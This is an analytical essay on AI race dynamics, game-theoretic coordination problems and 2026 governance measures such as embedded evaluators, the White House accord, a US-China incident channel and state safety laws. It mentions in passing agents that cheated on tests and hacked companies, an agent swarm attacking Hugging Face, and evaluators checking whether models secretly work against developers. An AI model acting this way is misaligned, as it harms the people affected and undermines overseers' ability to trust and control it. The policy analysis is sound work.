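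Tan also considers players with different beliefs, each of whom thinks it would build AI more safely than its rival. Suppose you think your AI would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.2 and your rival's with probability 0.3. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 to you, winning the race is worth an extra 2, on top of the prize. If the loss would be 200, winning is worth an extra 20. The players most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore have the strongest reason to race. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap" and thinks that Amodei, Altman and Musk have all justified their companies this way. These players disagree about who can be trusted with a leap, which may hinder coordination as much as disagreement about whether one is coming.

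Tan proposes sharing the prize as part of the remedy. In this model, nobody would gain by being first if the runner-up were guaranteed half the prize. Developers could also be made liable for unsafe AI, but courts couldn't enforce that liability if the AI caused human extinction.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports laboratory games in which players could avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold only by acting together. When players knew where the threshold was, they were virtually certain to cooperate. Uncertainty about how much damage crossing it would do made little difference. But when they didn't know where the threshold was, they faced a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation broke down.

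A hypothetical game illustrates this reasoning. Ten players must give a total of 150 units to prevent a disaster in which each would lose 40. If nine have given 15 each, the tenth will give the last 15, because keeping it would mean losing 40. She would still give if the loss could be anywhere from 20 to 60, since even 20 is more than 15.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 units. If the tenth player keeps back 15 units, the risk of disaster rises by 15 percentage points. She loses 6 units on average from the added risk, which is less than the 15 she keeps, so she doesn't give them. Each unit she gives would save the whole group 4 on average but save her only 0.4, and the other nine players can reason the same way.

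Reducing the uncertainty can restore cooperation. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, each unit given in that range lowers the risk by 5 percentage points and is worth 2 to the person who gives it, so giving is worthwhile again. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line between levels of uncertainty that allow cooperation and levels that prevent it, and players' behaviour in their experiment was highly sensitive to uncertainty around that line. A modest improvement in knowledge may therefore achieve nothing if the remaining uncertainty is still too great for cooperation.

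Uncertainty also made pledges less reliable. Players who knew the threshold mostly gave what they had pledged, but those who didn't know it pledged less than they had proposed for the group, then gave even less.

Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, says that agreements about a known threshold succeed because "nature herself enforces" them. A country that cheats brings the catastrophe on itself, so it needs no further punishment. AI developers don't have this help, because nobody can say at what level of ability an AI would set off an intelligence explosion. Estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, are too rough to locate such a threshold.

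In some ways, coordinating on AI is harder than coordinating on climate. Climate negotiators at least settled on a limit when the Copenhagen Accord recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2 degrees (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2013). AI has no equivalent, and many people who doubt a sudden leap don't accept that there is a threshold at all. A company that holds back an AI model may also give a rival a large advantage, whereas a country that cuts emissions is mostly giving something up for the common good.

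In other ways, coordinating on AI is easier than coordinating on emissions. An emissions agreement needs dozens of countries, while one on the most capable AI models might need only two countries and a handful of companies. The experiments were also laboratory games, whereas governments have inspectors, diplomats and years of dealings with each other.

The experiments still give a reason to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, even if those measurements never show when a leap will come. If measurement narrowed the range of dangerous abilities enough, rivals might find restraint worthwhile without trusting each other more. A narrower range could also encourage them to race up to its edge, so negotiators would need to leave a margin for error.

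### Can talk of a race start one?

Stories about a race can make a player less confident that her rival will slow down. If two believers each see a 50 per cent chance that the other will slow, slowing has an expected value of 0 and racing has one of −1.1, so both slow. If speeches about an unavoidable race cut that chance to 30 per cent, the values become −2.4 for slowing and −1.9 for racing, so both race, though neither has changed her mind about the danger. The prediction of a race is then self-fulfilling, as in Merton's bank run.

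In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning about the dangers of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including the temptation to cut corners. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have since promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes Marc Andreessen's claim that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Andreessen was arguing against AI safety regulation, so the idea of a race helped his case whether or not it was accurate. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the article, so it isn't independent support for his earlier warning.

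One objection is that rivalry exists whatever people call it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accept that the rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy. Roussel and colleagues note that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to a ban, cites Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Changing the vocabulary would not make such a company slow down if its leaders thought the risk was small.

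But rivals may not be racing towards the same thing. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy, while the United States concentrates on the most advanced models. If so, American officials who talk about a race to superintelligence may be overestimating how hard China is trying to win it, and could prompt China to try harder.

Coordination also depends on what kind of race people think they are in. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes a typical statement of the view it disputes: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Someone who believes this has no reason to find out whether a rival would slow down. That would be sensible if the rival were the doubter in the example, but a serious mistake if the rival were another believer. The only way to tell which is to ask for a commitment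 that a doubter wouldn't make without enforcement, such as being the first to slow down in a small way that others can check.

### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

In the original example, the believer and the doubter both gain from an enforceable agreement, but for different reasons. The doubter gains 3.2, of which 2 comes from avoiding a wasteful race and 1.2 from avoiding a catastrophe he thinks unlikely. The believer gains 9.2, of which 7.2 comes from avoiding catastrophe. They could sign the same agreement without settling who is right about *p*.

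Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend this approach for AI policy. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people who disagree about principles can still agree on a particular decision. They were writing about the division between researchers focused on AI's present harms and those focused on its long-term dangers, but the idea applies equally well to disagreement about a sudden leap, which may not be resolved in time to guide policy. The *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams did much the same when both endorsed independent audits.

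Such agreements tend to break when the reasons call for different measures, as they do with enforcement. If both players have promised to slow down, the doubter can gain 2.5 by secretly racing, while the believer would lose 5, so the inspectors are there mainly to watch the doubter. But if inspections cost each player 4, the agreement is worth only 2 to the doubter, less than the 2.8 he expects from a race, and he rejects it. The believer could solve this by paying most of the total cost of 8, since even paying 7 would leave her better off than racing.

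Vague terms also hinder coordination. Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) says that people in AI policy mean radically different things by "artificial intelligence". Some mean systems that will soon do all human intellectual work without help, and others refuse to take that possibility seriously. Both groups might sign a promise to develop "advanced AI" responsibly, then discover that one meant to stop building superintelligence and the other meant to test chatbots for bias.

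An agreement to audit may also not specify what happens after the audit. Suppose inspectors find that AI has made a company's research ten times faster. People who expect a sudden leap would see the start of an intelligence explosion and want everyone to stop, while people who doubt one would see a productive company and want to know how it was done. Their original disagreement would then return just when they need to decide how to respond.

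Negotiators could avoid some of this by deciding in advance what result would trigger a pause. Disagreement about the future helps here. Suppose a pause would reduce each player's payoff by 10. If the doubter sees a 5 per cent chance that inspectors will ever report such a result, his expected loss from promising to pause is only 0.5. The believer thinks the result much more likely and values the promise far more, so he can give her what she wants most while expecting to lose little. They would still have to agree on how to measure the acceleration, and she may worry that a leap lasting a few weeks would be over before the inspectors had written their report.

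## What has been agreed despite the disagreement?

By December 2026, AI companies and governments had agreed on several ways to monitor advanced AI, but not on any limit to how fast it may develop.

| | Who agreed | What it commits them to | Who checks | Does it require belief in a sudden leap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Staff of AI companies | Nothing | Nobody | No, only that one is possible |
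| Evaluator pledges, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Letting outsiders examine their work | Evaluators the companies choose | No |
| White House accord, September | Trump and the heads of six companies | Internal controls and outside audits | Auditors the companies choose | No |
| US-China dialogue, September | The two governments | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Nobody | No |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | Assessing serious risks and reporting incidents (binding) | The European Commission | No |
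| California, Illinois and New York laws | State legislators | Openness about safety (binding) | State authorities | No |

### A plan to slow down

The staff who signed the July letter asked for tools to slow automated AI research but didn't ask anyone to stop or pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Senior executives were among the signers, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. People can support building such tools without predicting a sudden takeoff. OpenAI endorsed the idea, but said the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

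By September, Dario Amodei thought that point had come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished product.
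2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which slows nothing down. It is meant to make later promises checkable, and Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step would slow companies down, but parts of it would need the government's help, such as the antitrust exemptions he asked for.

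Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the plan. He implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He argued that each company can judge for itself when to wait. That works if a careless company mostly harms itself, but agents belonging to someone else attacked Hugging Face.

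### Have the companies let the evaluators in?

Anthropic has kept most of its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can redact narrowly defined details, but METR can publicly object to the redactions without revealing their contents. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. The limit on model design may matter for detecting an intelligence explosion, since evaluators who can't see a model's design will find it harder to tell how much of its improvement came from better ideas rather than more computing power.

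Other evaluators get less, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. That would rule out Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, which has run a joint business group with the company since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

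On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and to check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

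A stricter rule covers what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system doesn't work, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners but concludes that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

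A dispute in October may also have made OpenAI's staff less willing to talk. The company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

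Even full access wouldn't guarantee reliable answers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from test results about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI well, and that the problem gets worse when many agents act together.

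### The White House accord and Clayton's task force

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The signatories left open whether to turn these steps into law later, according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026).

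Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Zuckerberg could sign because the accord doesn't address slowing AI development. Even an executive who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away doesn't want his company's models hacking into a bank. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology.

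But the accord also gave companies an easier promise to keep, because an auditor can assess a company's controls with far less access than an employee has. OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz takes the omission as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from that pledge.

Five days after the signing, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include the vice-president, the defence secretary and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend how the government should respond under its existing powers. Its report is due around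 the start of February 2027. Officials said it would leave risk management primarily to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

Clayton had already rejected a pause and argued that consumer-protection and product-liability law could deal with harm from AI (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Those laws mostly work after somebody has been hurt. They may be enough if AI's failures are small and frequent, since companies can learn from each lawsuit, but they would do little about a failure too large for anyone to compensate.

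The task force fits the administration's earlier approach. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office. In June 2026, he set up a pre-release review of frontier models, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes as voluntary.

### One dialogue, two names

In 2024 Chinese President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons, but little cooperation on AI followed. Xi and Trump then agreed in Beijing in 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Their teams also discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in late September (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

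At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a round of talks in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* China's foreign ministry called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

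The two names are weaker evidence of expectations than they seem. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. In official American usage, "super intelligence" therefore includes ordinary chatbots, and a Chinese negotiator can discuss it without accepting that superintelligence is near.

Agreeing on what counts as an incident will be harder. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent entered a Chinese university's computers and did no damage,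 Washington would have to tell Beijing under Triolo's rule but probably not under Chan's. People who fear a sudden leap in AI have reason to prefer Triolo's rule, because a harmless break-in may be the only warning.

On 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue existed and that the two countries were "establishing" the channel. He expected them to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He described most of this as still to come, and it isn't clear that the November round took place.

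### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act sets the strictest binding rules. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American accord, these rules don't let a company choose its own inspector.

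California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two as a transparency bill. The California and New York laws apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that this threshold spares them the cost.

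Legislators can justify all these laws by what AI already does, which is an argument that people who expect gradual progress can also accept. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws point to agents that cheated on tests and hacked companies, and describe these events as a "warning shot".

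The same laws would be less useful in a sudden takeoff. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in three weeks, a company that took the full 15 days to report an incident on the first day would leave only six days to respond. California does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, where an intelligence explosion would probably start, but the state has no power to slow them down.

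Compliance can also be shallow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one. He doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Transparency may have broad support partly because it requires companies to change so little.

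Amodei backed all three state bills but now thinks transparency isn't enough. In June he called for compulsory outside testing of AI models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and for a government agency that could block a dangerous model, as regulators can ground an aircraft.

### How much did opposed forecasts matter?

No company or government has adopted a measure that makes sense only to people who fear a sudden takeoff. Disagreement about takeoff may have blocked these stronger measures, but commercial rivalry alone would have the same effect, because a speed limit on AI development costs a company far more than an audit does.

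The AI companies are a useful test because several of their leaders say they share the same fear. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, Altman and Musk all supported Amodei's plan. If a lack of shared belief were the main obstacle, these four should have been able to agree on some limit among themselves, but three months later they had announced none. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already described this problem in July, and competition law makes it harder for the companies to coordinate. The leaders may also be less worried than they sound, but rivalry would be enough to stop them even if they were sincere.

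Trump doesn't doubt that AI will be transformative either. When he announced the task force, he said that many people think AI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and he has also said that "whoever wins AI wins". Clayton argues that being first will help America deal with AI's dangers, including "unidentified" ones (AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)). Both men describe AI as a race between nations, so evidence that a leap is near might make them hurry.

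Distrust explains much of the lack of agreement between the United States and China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told an expert panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Each government would have reason to be wary even if both made the same forecasts.

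Verification is another obstacle. Anthropic and METR needed weeks to negotiate what six people could see and publish, even though both wanted the arrangement. Inspectors from a rival country would presumably face much tougher terms.

Forecasts more clearly affected what people asked for. In July, OpenAI favored slowing down later; in September, Amodei favored slowing down now, and a few days later Zuckerberg opposed slowing down as an industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Someone who thinks a sudden takeoff is impossible could support the first three but would see little point in the fourth. The leading proposals in Congress, as AP lists them, are mostly similar to the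 first three, including safety standards, continuous evaluation and compulsory incident reports.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that rival accounts of AI narrow the policies governments consider, because people who fear extinction push for central control, enthusiasts reject regulation, and some critics of present harms regard reform as futile. Their evidence is one manifesto from each group, and manifestos tend to take extreme positions. The measures adopted by 2026 mostly lie between those extremes, which suggests the rival accounts left more room for compromise than Oldenburg and Papyshev feared.

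On this evidence, commercial rivalry and distrust of China would probably have prevented a speed limit even if everyone had expected a sudden leap. Disagreement made it easier to refuse one, because a politician or executive could always cite an expert who thought it unnecessary. The disagreement probably did more harm in Congress, where legislators were also slow to act for ordinary reasons. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree.

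### Did the delay help or hurt?

Amodei, who now wants to slow down, thinks it made little sense to do so in 2023. The AI systems of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compares studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the people who doubted the danger in 2023 prevented a wasted pause, and perhaps a backlash that would have made people less willing to accept the next request for a pause.

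Waiting has also let companies try out arrangements before legislators write them into law. Few people drafting a bill in 2023 would have thought to specify who may publish what an engineer tells an inspector in private. Legislators can now see which terms work for METR and Apollo and draft accordingly.

This is an argument against an early pause, but the slower, duller preparations would have been worth starting in 2023 under any forecast. Evaluators could have had three more years to improve their tests. Triolo says the United States and China both need domestic systems for reporting serious incidents before the channel between them can work. The United States still has no national law requiring such reports, so a delay at home is now holding up diplomacy. People with opposed forecasts could have agreed on reporting in 2023, as they largely do today, if they had spent less time arguing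 about extinction.

The harm from the lost time depends on which forecast is right. If progress is gradual, Congress can pass a reporting law in 2027 or 2028 and improve it later. But if Amodei is right about how soon a swarm of agents could seize the internet, the danger could begin in March 2027. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will also end that month if they started when the agreement was signed.
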